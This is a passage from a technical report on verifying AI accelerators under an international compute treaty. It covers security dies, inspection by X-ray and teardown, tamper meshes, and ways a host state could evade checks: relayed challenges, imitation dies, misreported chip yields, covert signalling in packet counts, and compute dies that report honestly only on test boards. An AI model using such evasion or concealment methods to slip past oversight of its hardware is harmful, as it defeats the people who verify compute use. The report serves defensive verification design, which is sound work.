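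Ordinary authentication is too slow for its timing to show that the die is inside the package. Tashdid and colleagues estimate 2 nanoseconds to read their PUF and under 32 nanoseconds to calculate a hash, but 5 to 30 microseconds for the full exchange, which sends up to a megabyte of encrypted data between the dies. If an inspector's timing measurement could vary by 1 microsecond, the genuine die could be 100 metres away at the end of an optical fibre. Routing the exchange through the server's processor and software would add more uncertainty.

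A faster exchange could run as follows.

1. The inspector's tester and the security die use a shared secret and a nonce to calculate two strings of 64 bits.
2. The tester sends one random bit. A 0 asks for the next bit of one string, and a 1 asks for the next bit of the other.
3. The die replies through a few logic gates, within a nanosecond or two, and the tester records the delay.
4. They repeat this for all 64 positions.

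A relay can't wait for each question, so it has to query the distant die beforehand and guess which string the tester will choose. Half of its guesses will be right, and half of the wrong ones will still give the correct bit. It therefore answers three rounds in four correctly, and its chance of passing all 64 is 0.75<sup>64</sup>, or about 1 in 100 million.

A timing check would require a tester touching dedicated contacts close to the package. Even with nanosecond accuracy, it would locate the die only to within about 15 centimetres, so the die could be in the neighbouring package on the same board. Timing is useful for ruling out a relay from another room, but it can't replace inspecting the inside of the package.

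#### Using the compute die's signals as the reply

Another approach is to request a response that depends on the adjacent compute die. For example, the security die could switch the compute die's reset on and off in a secret pattern while the inspector watched the package's power draw. A relay could easily copy the pattern, because each change lasts long enough for a message to cross a building. A rigged compute die could also respond to the false security die during the test.

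Heavy traffic is harder to relay. Suppose the security die is an interlock that signs a hash only of data that has passed through it. If the inspector sends random data through the package at the H100's full NVLink speed, a relay has to deliver all of it to the distant die. That would take about nine fast network cards per accelerator, which would be hard to hide in a rack. The test proves that the inspector's data went through the genuine die, but the host could still have a second route that it leaves unused during tests.

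### Imaging through the lid

X-ray tomography combines images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image of the package. Solder and copper absorb X-rays much more strongly than silicon, so the joints and larger wires stand out. An inspector can see whether a die of the right size is in the right place and whether its joints match the drawings.

In *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology*, Yahyaei, Khan and colleagues (2026) scanned an Nvidia Tesla P100, an older accelerator that also mounts its processor and HBM on an interposer. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, they could see the microbumps and the vertical channels through the interposer, but not the fine wiring just beneath the microbumps. An inspector would want to check that wiring for a route around the security die.

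They advise that features be two to three times larger than the resolution, because a defect is usually a fraction of the part's size. At a resolution of 0.7 µm, that means features of about 1.4 to 2.1 µm. A microbump at a 45 µm pitch is easily large enough. The copper pads of a hybrid bond at a 9 µm pitch would probably also show up, but many interposer wires would not.

Factory scanners are coarser. For a typical production line, Yahyaei and colleagues simulated an X-ray source with a 10 µm spot, 15 cm from the sample and 50 cm from the detector. The spot's width alone blurs the image by 10 × 35 ÷ 50, or 7 µm. The simulated scan used only ten one-second exposures of a region less than a millimetre across. A scan like this could find a missing microbump but might overlook a cracked one.

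Large packages make the problem worse because the sample needs room to turn without hitting the source. The X-ray microscope in *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) reduces it by adding optical magnification, which lets the source sit farther away.

Treaty inspectors could limit the scan to the area around the security die. *Anisotropic thermal conductivity of high bandwidth memory* (2023) describes a scan of an HBM stack at 1 µm that used 1,440 images and clearly showed each memory layer. At an assumed 5 seconds per image, such a scan would take 2 hours. If one scan covers 4 square millimetres, a B200's 1,600 square millimetres of dies would need 400 scans, or about 33 days. A narrow scan also protects the host's secrets, since it shows little of the compute die. But a bypass could run anywhere between the compute die and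 the edge of the package, so inspectors should scan some packages completely.

#### Seeing the circuit itself

X-rays can resolve much finer detail, but not yet through a whole package. Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (*Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, 2026) imaged part of a 130-nanometre chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres, enough to reconstruct wires 160 nanometres wide. They scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours with their previous detector, and they think 2 hours would have given similar quality.

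They first thinned the chip to 3.32 µm of circuit layers and 8.6 µm of silicon, so the method would destroy a package. At the same thickness, a 4-square-millimetre security die contains about 11,000 volumes of the size they scanned. Scanning them all would take over 12 years at 10 hours per volume, or two and a half years at 2 hours per volume.

Fonseca and colleagues give the resolution of commercial X-ray scanners as 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre. Particle accelerators built as X-ray sources have reached 4 nanometres, but few states have one and none could scan a whole shipment with it. For now, X-rays can confirm the outline and joints of the security die in a package, but evidence about its circuit has to come from the audit of loose dies.

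#### Sound and hybrid bonds

Ultrasound reflects strongly from gaps, so an acoustic microscope can find places where two surfaces have separated, which might reveal that someone has opened and reattached a joint. At an assumed frequency of 200 megahertz, the wavelength in silicon is about 42 µm, so the image will not show fine joints individually. Scanning a package 50 millimetres square in lines 50 µm apart would take about 8 minutes at half a second per line. The lid and the material beneath it weaken the sound, so acoustic scanning too works best before the lid goes on.

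*Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single method reliably catches all the defects in hybrid bonds. X-ray tomography becomes slow near the submicrometre range, and the radiation dose limits how much detail it can capture. Acoustic images become noisy and lose contrast at fine pitches. Terahertz waves, which lie between microwaves and infrared light, show faults in the insulating layers well but can't inspect everything quickly enough.

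They recommend combining the methods and training software to recognise defects in the results. Because real defects are rare, the software would partly learn from artificial images. That may work well for manufacturing faults, but a host that knew the training data could try to design a bypass that looked like a normal package. Both states would also have to trust the software. The original images should therefore stay available for human inspectors.

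### Electrical fingerprints of the connections

Small differences in a wire or joint change how long a signal takes to cross it. MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a patent granted in June, describes using these delays as a fingerprint. One chiplet triggers another to send a signal through the interposer and measures the signal that arrives. Later measurements should match the first if nobody has altered the chiplets or the connections.

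This method needs the compute die to send the signal. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) avoids that by using the power network that all the dies in a package share. A trusted chiplet switches some of its own circuits on and off at a range of frequencies, which makes the supply voltage ripple, and sensors elsewhere on the chiplet measure the ripple. An extra circuit or altered connection nearby changes the network's impedance, its resistance to changing currents, even if the circuit is inactive.

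Monfared and colleagues built the system on a multi-die FPGA, with one layout containing 32 pairs of sensors and switching circuits. For each test, the verifier picks a random set of switching circuits, sensors and frequencies. Each combination gives a different pattern, so replaying an old recording would not work. They report detecting a hardware Trojan and tampering with the interposer.

This is promising for the location claim, because a security die moved to another package would measure a different power network. But an accelerator produces much more electrical noise than an FPGA, so the security die should probably take the measurement while it holds the compute die in reset, at the same voltage and temperature each time. The security die would also need room for the sensors, and auditors would have to examine them.

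Both methods compare the package with an earlier measurement. If a bypass was already there when the inspectors took that measurement, it becomes part of the normal fingerprint. Tashdid and colleagues suggest a way to find one without a trusted reference:

1. The interposer contains pairs of routes that should have equal delays, with switches along each route. A switch in its crossed position delays the signal more than one in its straight position.
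2. The controller sets all the switches to crossed, sends a signal down both routes and notes which one wins.
3. It sets the losing route's switches to straight, one after another, until that route wins consistently.
4. It records how many switches that took and compares the number with those for other pairs.

A hidden tap would add delay and make one pair stand out from the rest. But the idea needs an interposer with adjustable routes, which is still mostly a research topic. The evidence so far comes from simulations.

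A simpler test works on today's passive interposers. The inspector sends a fast pulse into one of the package's contacts and times the echoes, which come from places where the wire branches or ends. A timing resolution of 10 picoseconds corresponds to roughly 0.75 millimetres of wire. If an external link should end at the security die but also branches to the compute die, the branch may produce an extra echo. The test could miss a very short branch, or a separate wire from a contact that the inspector didn't test.

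### Taking a sample apart

Teardown gives the strongest evidence about the few packages that undergo it. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that imaging and teardown need expensive equipment, skilled analysts and a lot of time, so laboratories usually reserve them for small samples, high-risk batches and suspicious parts. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) proposes combining destructive imaging with cut-and-choose, the same kind of random sampling used to audit loose dies.

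The HBM study shows how a teardown can begin. The researchers removed the memory from a commercial graphics card by melting the solder between the interposer and the substrate, cutting the interposer to separate the memory from the processor, and grinding away the rest of the interposer until they reached the base die. Treaty inspectors would want to examine the interposer too, so they would have to photograph each layer before grinding it off. If two dies were joined by a hybrid bond, there would be no solder between them to melt, so the laboratory would have to grind through one die to reach the other.

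Teardown is also the greatest threat to the host's secrets. One compromise would be to cut out the compute die under joint supervision and let the host destroy it immediately. The verifying state would keep the security die and the interposer, which are enough to check the security die's circuit and the wiring that leads to it. It would learn nothing about how the compute die uses that wiring.

#### Sampling with an imperfect test

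Package imaging will miss some altered packages, so the sampling formula for loose dies needs another term. If a fraction *f* of the packages is altered and the test catches a fraction *d* of those, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1 per cent of packages are altered and the test catches 80 per cent of those, *f* × *d* is 0.008, and inspectors have to check 373 packages to be 95 per cent confident of catching at least one altered package.

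| Share of altered packages the test catches | Packages to check if 1% are altered |
|---|---|
| 100% | 299 |
| 80% | 373 |
| 50% | 598 |
| 20% | 1,497 |

The states would have to measure the 80 per cent detection rate themselves, perhaps by secretly mixing altered packages into a trial batch. If the inspectors found 40 of 50 altered packages, the true rate could still be as low as about 69 per cent, so the sample should be roughly 435 packages. The measured rate would also apply only to the kinds of alteration in the trial.

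If the test wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest packages, a sample of 373 would produce about seven false alarms. The states should agree beforehand to tear down any flagged package and not to treat one false alarm as evidence of cheating.

### Inspecting one shipment

Suppose the host orders 10,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, with a security die soldered beside the compute die. The numbers are illustrative.

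1. Inspectors enrol the security dies, complete the audit of a random sample and deliver about 10,100 of the remaining dies to the assembler under seal. They also image a sample of loose interposers, whose fine wiring will be hard to see later.
2. The assembler solders the dies while inspectors watch. Before the lid goes on, each die answers a challenge and an infrared camera photographs its back. The inspectors record which key is in which package and destroy the scrapped dies.
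3. Every finished package goes into a shielded box on the inspectors' test board. It answers another challenge, and the inspectors record its electrical fingerprint and check the external links for unexpected echoes. At 5 minutes per package, ten test boards would take about three and a half days.
4. The states draw 373 packages at random for X-ray scans around the security die. At 2 hours each, four scanners would take about eight days. A few of these packages also get a complete scan.
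5. The states draw 29 of the scanned packages for teardown, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching a change present in 10 per cent of the shipment. The laboratories compare what they find with the scans, which also tests how well the scans work.
6. The other packages wait under seal until the results are in. If a teardown finds an undeclared connection, the whole shipment stays there while the states investigate.
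7. After installation, inspectors challenge all the accelerators at the same moment, so that no die can answer for a package and then move to another. They repeat the fingerprint measurements and keep these as the baseline for later visits.

The teardowns would destroy accelerators worth $870,000, or about 0.3 per cent of the shipment's price. The inspection, including grinding and microscope work, would probably delay delivery by three or four weeks.

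## Resistance to removal, rework and substitution

After delivery, the host state has unsupervised access to the accelerators between inspections. It could remove the security die, replace it with an imitation, or cut or reroute its connections. It could also divert compute dies before they are packaged with a security die.

| Threat | Equipment | Likely damage | Trace left | Main countermeasure |
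|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the die | Precision heating or grinding tools | Cracked dies and broken joints nearby | An empty space, disturbed resin | A function the compute die cannot run without |
| Fitting an imitation | The same, plus a chip factory | The same, plus faulty new joints | Fresh solder, and a failed challenge unless the host has the key | A unique key in each die |
| Cutting or rerouting connections | A focused ion beam machine and fine probes | Broken wires close to the cut | A damaged lid or shield, altered electrical readings | Tamper-sensing meshes and sensors |
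| Diverting packages | An ordinary assembly line | None | None in the package, but missing dies and memory | Counting parts from the factory onwards |

Diversion takes the least skill, because the host never has to open a finished package.

### Taking a finished package apart

Heat can remelt microbumps after assembly. Engineers removed and replaced dies on older ceramic modules, but those modules had no resin around the joints. The resin in a modern package makes replacing a die difficult and perhaps impossible. The heat also reaches the neighbouring dies.

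Finer joints are harder to remake. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel is testing packages with a bump pitch of 25 µm. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and open joints become much more likely. Factories face these problems even with new, clean dies, so the problems would presumably be worse for someone working on a used package.

The removed die may not survive either. Microchip, which makes chips that customers solder directly to circuit boards, advises against reusing them in finished products after removal. Vashistha and colleagues don't consider recycled chiplets a major threat, because removal takes a lot of effort and may break the die. But they have in mind counterfeiters, who, unlike a state, need to make a profit.

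The host might not need to preserve the security die, since running the accelerator unsupervised requires only a working compute die and memory. It has to preserve the security die only if it wants the die to keep answering inspectors' challenges.

Hybrid bonds are much harder to separate. Applied Materials' *Why the World Needs an Integrated Chiplet-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonder* explains that the bond is temporary until heating makes it permanent. After heating, the parts cannot be separated without damage, according to Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration*. Both companies promote bonding technology, and neither gives a failure rate. Adeia's document also presents a process that allows rework, so the states should specify the bonding process. They should also keep inspectors present until the heating is finished.

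The host could grind away a security die that sits on top of the compute die, even if the bond between them is permanent. The compute die might still work afterwards, unless its power or data passed through the security die.

An active interposer would be the hardest part to replace, because every other die sits on it. If a package has two compute dies and eight memory stacks, and each has a 90 per cent chance of surviving a move to a new interposer, all ten would survive in only 35 per cent of packages. This difficulty further supports the design that Williams and colleagues prefer.

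No one appears to have published measurements, for either type of joint, of how often a laboratory can remove one die from an AI accelerator package and leave the rest working. Research on failure analysis doesn't establish this rate, because failure-analysis laboratories open packages to find faults and rarely need them to work again. The states could run their own trial, but a host that practised on thousands of packages would probably achieve a higher success rate than the one measured in the trial.

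### Imitations and the payment-card fraud

How hard the security die is to imitate depends on its job. Almost any simple circuit can replace a die that only holds a reset wire at the right voltage, but if the die carries all the external traffic, the replacement has to be just as fast.

However, the host would already have the design, because the states publish it so they can audit it. The host's own factory could make copies that have different keys and don't enforce the treaty's rules. Genuine security dies would not exchange data with the copies, but a secret cluster containing only copies would run normally. A compliant compute die could also reject a copy, but the host's own industry could design one that accepts it. Publishing the design therefore makes the die easier to audit and to imitate, so verification depends more on copies being difficult to fit and on an accurate count of compute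 dies.

An imitation also needs a genuine key to fool inspectors. Scher and Thiergart call key theft the main security problem for chips that report their location, because whoever has the key can fake the report. A hostile compute die is well placed to steal the key. Vashistha and colleagues say that a neighbouring chiplet can pick up electrical and thermal signals far more precisely than equipment outside the package. *Spying Across Chiplets* (2026) notes that earlier research had described such threats without demonstrating one chiplet spying on another in the same package.

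Instead of stealing the key, the host could leave the genuine die in place and put another chip in front of it. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud et al., 2015) describes how criminals did this to payment cards. In 2010, researchers showed that a general-purpose circuit board could intercept messages between a card and a shop's terminal. About 40 forged cards using the same idea appeared in 2011. Each contained a chip cut from a stolen card and a second chip that communicated with the terminal, both fitted into the body of another stolen card.

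The second chip relayed most messages to the genuine one. Ferradi's slides of the same title show that when the terminal asked for a PIN check, the second chip answered without relaying the request. The criminals made 7,000 transactions, and the net loss was less than €600,000, or at most €15,000 per card.

The cards fooled shop terminals but had obvious physical flaws. Heat had deformed the plastic, glue was visible around the chip, and the cards were 0.4 to 0.7 millimetres too thick. X-rays revealed the added wires. Even so, the full forensic investigation took three months, partly because the criminals had locked the second chip to stop anyone reading its program.

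The fraud supports the case for two of the defences already described. A signature on every important answer would have prevented the second chip from forging those answers. Physical inspection also found what an electronic check had not. An accelerator package is much harder to alter than a plastic card, but a state has far more money and skill than a criminal gang.

### Packages that never receive the die

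If the host's industry makes the compute dies, the host can send some of them to a secret assembly line. The resulting accelerators show no damage because nobody has altered them.

If a 300-millimetre wafer yields 60 good compute dies and each accelerator uses two, a secret cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 333 wafers.

The host might not have to hide any wafers if it can lie about how many dies are faulty. Suppose a factory makes compute dies for a million accelerators, each of which needs two. It tells inspectors that 60 per cent of the dies work, when the true figure is 65 per cent. At the reported yield, it would have to make 3.33 million dies to deliver 2 million good ones, but 2.17 million would work. The surplus of about 167,000 is enough for about 83,000 unsupervised accelerators.

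Inspectors should therefore count every compute die and watch the factory destroy the ones it rejects. They should also count HBM stacks, because a diverted compute die needs memory, which may have to come from a third country. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips through their supply chain over searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips.

### Sensing an intrusion

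A tamper-sensing mesh is a long, thin conductor that winds back and forth through the wall of an enclosure. A circuit measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone cuts the conductor. Petrie and Aarne also describe using radio waves inside the enclosure to detect tampering, although the prototype they cite has been tested only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, rapid temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. A battery keeps them running when the accelerator is unplugged.

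The mesh can also serve as an enclosure PUF, which needs no battery. The security die derives its key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so cutting the mesh destroys the key. Inspectors can quickly check a package by testing whether it can still sign with its enrolled key. If it can, the enclosure is probably intact.

An enclosure PUF may take seconds to read, while an active sensor can respond in milliseconds. The key also passes through wires and registers while the die uses it, and an attacker might read it there. Petrie and Aarne suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF. A design meant to resist a state should probably use both active sensors and a PUF.

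The security die can also monitor its own connections. Vashistha and colleagues propose regularly measuring the resistance of the interposer's wires and vertical channels and comparing it with stored values. These checks could reveal a cut or added wire, as could the power-network measurements that Monfared and colleagues use. The sensors have to be part of the original design because they can't be added to a finished die.

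Another sensor protects the back of the die, where an attacker could use a laser or an ion beam. Working transistors emit faint light, and a coating reflects some of it to other transistors, which detect a change if someone damages the coating. The coating also blocks infrared light, so inspectors would need to take their infrared photograph before the assembler applied it.

### Enclosing a kilowatt

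FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. Its highest rating, Level 4, requires a protective envelope that is very likely to detect a break-in attempt from any direction. The module must then erase its unprotected keys immediately, even without outside power. It must also detect abnormal voltages and temperatures, and the latest version, FIPS 140-3, adds protection against deliberately induced faults.

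Certification shows that a design has these features and passed a laboratory's tests, but not how much a state would have to spend to defeat it. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines had the top physical rating. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and find the cost per device hard to estimate.

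The manufacturers also keep their protective features secret, which a treaty could not easily allow. Both states would want to know how the enclosure worked, so the host would know what it had to defeat.

Heat is the main reason that an accelerator is harder to enclose than a cryptographic card. A plastic mesh layer 100 µm thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree and an area of 1,600 square millimetres, would add about 8°C if a card dissipated 25 watts through it. With a 1,000-watt accelerator, it would add more than 300°C. Thinning the layer to 5 µm would reduce that to about 16°C, but the mesh would be much harder to make and handle.

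The enclosure could instead surround the cooling plate as well as the package. Pipes would then have to pass through the enclosure wall, and an attacker might get in through any of the openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest a sealed loop of coolant inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. For air cooling, they suggest metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a tool. Either solution takes up space that the accelerator's designers may not have.

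A larger enclosure, such as one around a whole rack, would be easier to fit to existing equipment but would complicate repairs. If 2 per cent of accelerators failed each year, a rack of 72 would have about seven failures in five years. The operator would have to install spares at the start and leave the failed accelerators in place, or open the enclosure and give the host a chance to tamper. Defeating one enclosure would also give the host access to all 72 accelerators.

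A reasonable compromise for a first security die mounted beside the compute die would be to put the mesh over only the security die and its wires. This would protect the keys and keep the mesh out of the main heat path. The mesh would not detect a new connection elsewhere in the package, so inspectors would still have to look for one.

### Disabling the accelerator

Erasing the keys is a sufficient response to tampering if the security die only reports, but it may not be enough if the die enforces a limit, because the host could still replace the security die and keep using the compute die.

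Besides the capacitors described earlier, Petrie and Aarne list two ways to destroy the processor. One uses antifuses, tiny open switches that close permanently when a high voltage is applied. The designer would spread thousands or millions of these through the compute die, which would work only while they were in the right pattern. This offers little protection if the compute die's designer works for the host. The other method puts nanothermite, a material that burns extremely hot, on the chip's surface. It doesn't require trusting the compute die's designer, but it is more experimental, and data centre operators would understandably object to it.

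If false alarms made 0.1 per cent of 100,000 accelerators destroy themselves each year, the host would lose 100 of them, worth $3 million. A cooling failure could also set off the temperature sensors in a whole room at once. Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree would prevent some false alarms, but an attacker would then need to disable only one kind. Petrie and Aarne would instead let each sensor trigger the response on its own, which protects better against attack but produces more false alarms.

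### Altering 10,000 accelerators

The host has to destroy some packages to get working altered ones. If a fraction *y* of attempts succeeds, altering *N* accelerators consumes *N* ÷ *y* packages. The illustrative table uses a target of 10,000 altered accelerators and a price of $30,000 each.

| Success rate | Packages consumed | Packages ruined | Value of ruined packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10,526 | 526 | $16 million |
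| 90% | 11,111 | 1,111 | $33 million |
| 70% | 14,286 | 4,286 | $129 million |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10,000 | $300 million |
| 30% | 33,333 | 23,333 | $700 million |

At a 70 per cent success rate, the host uses about 14,300 packages and has to explain what happened to 4,300 of them. The 4,300 figure assumes the host returns the altered accelerators to their declared data centre, where inspectors may examine them. If it moves them to a secret site, it has to explain what happened to all 14,300.

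Cost alone would not deter a determined state. If 70 per cent of altered packages work, each working accelerator costs about $43,000 in hardware instead of $30,000. Labour is also affordable. At an assumed four hours per package, the work would take 57,000 hours, or about 29 people working for a year. An ion beam edit that took 40 hours per package would need about 570,000 machine-hours, enough to occupy more than 70 machines for a year. Another state's intelligence services might notice the purchase of that many machines.

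The ruined packages are harder to deal with. If 2 per cent of accelerators normally fail each year, a fleet of a million would have about 20,000 failures a year. An extra 4,300 might pass for an unusually bad year, so counting failures would not be enough to detect them.

The states could require the host to hand over every failed package whole. In this example, about 18 per cent of the failed packages would have been ruined in attempts to alter them. Inspectors who examined 16 failed packages at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these, assuming they could recognise the damage. They would have to examine about 299 working accelerators to have the same chance of finding an altered one, so it would be best to start with the failed packages.

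The advantage shrinks as the host's success rate rises. At 95 per cent, inspectors would have to examine about 116 failed packages. The host might also burn or crush its ruined packages to hide the evidence, so the treaty should treat any package returned without a recognisable security die as a suspected violation. Petrie and Aarne also recommend rules for access during maintenance, so that the host can't use repairs to disguise tampering.

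Inspectors get repeated chances to detect an altered package because it stays altered. Suppose the host returns 10,000 altered accelerators to a fleet of 4 million, and inspectors examine 300 working accelerators at random each year. They would have about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator in the first year and an 89 per cent chance within three years. These figures assume that inspection always reveals an alteration and that the host can't predict which packages will be chosen.

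### Covert cheating and open defection

Unlike a host that cheats in secret, one that openly leaves the treaty does not have to hide equipment, staff and ruined packages. It can ignore a security die that only reports. If the die enforces a limit, the host can alter packages on a large scale and accept the losses. With a million accelerators and a 70 per cent success rate, it would end up with 700,000 unrestricted ones.

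At four hours per package, 1,000 workstations running 8,000 hours a year would rework the whole fleet in six months. The first 10,000 working accelerators would be ready in about three days, so physical protection alone would give the other state very little warning before the host had a useful cluster. If each package took 40 hours, the first 10,000 would take about a month.

The host could also develop its method in secret before leaving, using a few packages that it reported as ordinary failures. Its staff might be trained and its equipment ready by the time it expelled the inspectors. An enforcement die would therefore need a tamper response that destroys most of the accelerators the host tries to alter. Even if only 5 per cent of attempts succeeded, the same fleet of a million would yield 50,000 unrestricted accelerators, which could be enough for a large training run.

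## What an unaudited compute die can still conceal

Even if inspectors have confirmed that the security die is genuine, intact and wired as designed, the compute die beside it still has billions of transistors that the verifying state has never examined. Some of the statements the security die signs will depend on those transistors.

### Where the evidence comes from

The security die uses its own circuits to measure how many bytes cross its link, when they cross, and its own supply voltage. It can test other facts, for example by repeating a calculation and comparing the answers. The rest come from the compute die's own reports, such as performance counters, firmware hashes and a list of the operations it has run.

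| Source of the evidence | Example of a treaty claim | How a dishonest compute die could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation | These accelerators sent less than 1 terabyte a day outside their approved group | Use another connection |
| A test | The declared model produced these answers | Do other work as well |
| The compute die's reports | This accelerator performed fewer than 10<sup>21</sup> operations last month | Report a lower number |

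Many proposed rules need evidence about the number or precision of a chip's operations, and neither is visible from the external links. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that an agreement can set its threshold as a total number of operations or as operations per second. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also lists limits on the numerical precision of chip operations as a way to separate AI from other work.

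Built-in attestation does not solve this. Ansari notes that the H100's trusted execution environment, the protected area that produces its attestations, is on the accelerator itself. If the host's industry made the accelerator, a security die that passed on such an attestation would add a reliable signature to a measurement that might be false.

### False counters

Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count operations across a cluster. Each interlock keeps a log with an entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it now holds, and sends this log ahead of any outgoing data. The receiving interlock adds the new entries to its own log. Where two entries for the same accelerator differ, it keeps the higher number. Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting when data goes back and forth. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million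 accelerators takes about 30 megabytes.

The security dies control the logs, but not the original count of each accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can get this count from performance counters, from the code sent to the accelerator or from its power draw. If the counters record only half the operations, every log in the cluster will contain the error. Reading the code helps only if the accelerator runs it as written.

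A safer method is to rely on elapsed time, as with licences, and assume that each accelerator did as much work as it could have. For example, 10,000 H100s could perform at most 5.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> 8-bit operations in 30 days. If the host used 40 per cent of that capacity, this method would overstate its work by a factor of 2.5. The states could allow for that when they set the threshold.

This method needs a reliable figure for the accelerator's top speed, and the advertised figure may be too low. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, points out that the full H100 die has 144 computing units, but the product uses only 132. Manufacturers routinely disable some units to allow for defects. A host that secretly kept all 144 running would gain 9 per cent. On the A100, which uses 108 of 128 units, it would gain 19 per cent.

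### Work that stays inside the package

A security die on the external links can't observe a job that one accelerator does alone. An H100's 80 gigabytes of HBM could hold a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an accelerator can generate 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second. That output is about 4 kilobytes a second, and the links can carry about 240 million times as much.

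A security die in the path to external memory could miss such work too. d-Matrix's Corsair has 2 gigabytes of on-chip memory, just enough for a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. One of the small models that d-Matrix suggests for AI agents is that size.

Training a very large model this way is much less practical. At an assumed 40 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 2.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a year. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to O'Gara and colleagues. One H100 would take about 4,000 years to perform that many. To finish much sooner, a host needs thousands of accelerators that exchange data constantly, and the security dies would record the exchange. This blind spot is therefore tolerable in a treaty that limits very large training runs, but serious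 in one that restricts how states use models they already have.

### Undocumented connections

The argument about training holds only if the compute die has no other fast connection. Cankaya and colleagues make a similar assumption about their proposed gateway, which records hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. They list radio emissions, signals on power lines and heat as ways for data to escape without passing through it.

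These channels are slow. Exchanging 100 gigabytes of gradients between two accelerators would take about a tenth of a second over NVLink, but more than nine days over a hidden channel carrying 1 megabit a second. Such a channel is useless for ordinary distributed training, but it could carry the text that about 30 accelerators generate.

A compute die can also hide messages in traffic that the security die does record. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a 100-gigabit link carries up to 625,000 small packets in each 10-millisecond window. By varying the number of packets, the sender can convey about 19 bits per window, or 1.9 kilobits a second. Varying their order could convey much more.

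Their gateway prevents most of this by holding the packets and releasing a fixed number, in a fixed order, on a fixed schedule. A security die on NVLink couldn't use the same 10-millisecond window, because it would have to store 9 gigabytes of traffic. A window of 1 microsecond would need less than a megabyte of storage, but any signalling that survived could then happen 10,000 times as often. It would be more practical to do this only for the slower traffic that leaves the approved group of accelerators.

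### Good behaviour under test

Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees worked on modifications that let cars pass tests they should have failed. A compute die could similarly recognise an inspector's test board from the unusual workload or the missing network, and report accurate counts only there.

Inspectors can make concealment harder by testing accelerators during ordinary use, at times the compute die can't predict. They can also require a result before revealing which part of it they will check. Petrie and Aarne suggest periodically improving the software that classifies workloads and rerunning it on old logs. Cheating that escapes detection at first could then be caught by tests that don't exist yet.

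An unaudited compute die can still conceal its top speed by running slowly during a speed test, so a benchmark gives only a lower limit.

### The case against a root-of-trust chiplet

Williams and colleagues object to root-of-trust chiplets because an untrusted factory could compromise them and because the chiplets can monitor neighbouring dies only to a limited extent. They add that the network between the dies may also contain a Trojan, which could route data around the chiplet's defences.

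The objection about manufacture applies to any security hardware. Williams and colleagues' solution, an active interposer, also needs a factory that its users trust, and that factory could make a security die instead. Auditing loose dies reduces the risk but does not remove it. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) evaluated existing countermeasures and recommend combining several, because they found that no single technique gives enough protection.

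Cankaya and colleagues go further and avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. In their gateway, the verifying state's own processor calculates the hashes. An optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything that processor sends out, so the host can confirm that it sends only hashes. Part of this approach could also work for security dies. Their reports leave the package over a slow link, where the host could inspect each one before forwarding it. That would reduce the host's fear of spying, but the verifying state would still need confidence in the die that produced the report.

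The objection about the network is weaker for an interlock on a passive interposer. The chiplets that Williams and colleagues criticise depend on a network to bring them information, whereas an interlock is wired directly into the data path, and a passive interposer has no circuits that could redirect the data. The interlock therefore receives the data needed to check a treaty claim about traffic between accelerators.

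The objection is correct that a security chiplet cannot verify claims about what happens inside the compute die, but an active interposer cannot verify them either. The verifying state has to test the compute die's results instead.

### Rechecking a random share of the work

The security die can check the compute die's reports of its work by repeating a small part of that work. Petrie suggests such checks for his memory-side chiplet, and Petrie and Aarne describe them more generally. The checks might be adapted for a distrusted compute die.

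1. The host declares an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and says where the inputs came from.
2. The compute die does the work. It sends the security die hashes of the inputs and the result, arranged in a Merkle tree so that the security die can check any part separately.
3. The security die then chooses some blocks of the result at random.
4. It asks for the inputs to those blocks, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
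5. If an answer differs, the security die records a failure.

The compute die must commit to its results before it has information about which blocks the security die will check. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices gives a result that divides into 4,096 square blocks. Recomputing one block takes about 268 million operations and 2.1 million input numbers. Rechecking one block in 192 means recomputing about 21 of them.

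If the host falsifies *n* blocks, the chance that the security die catches at least one is:

1 − (191 ÷ 192)<sup>*n*</sup>

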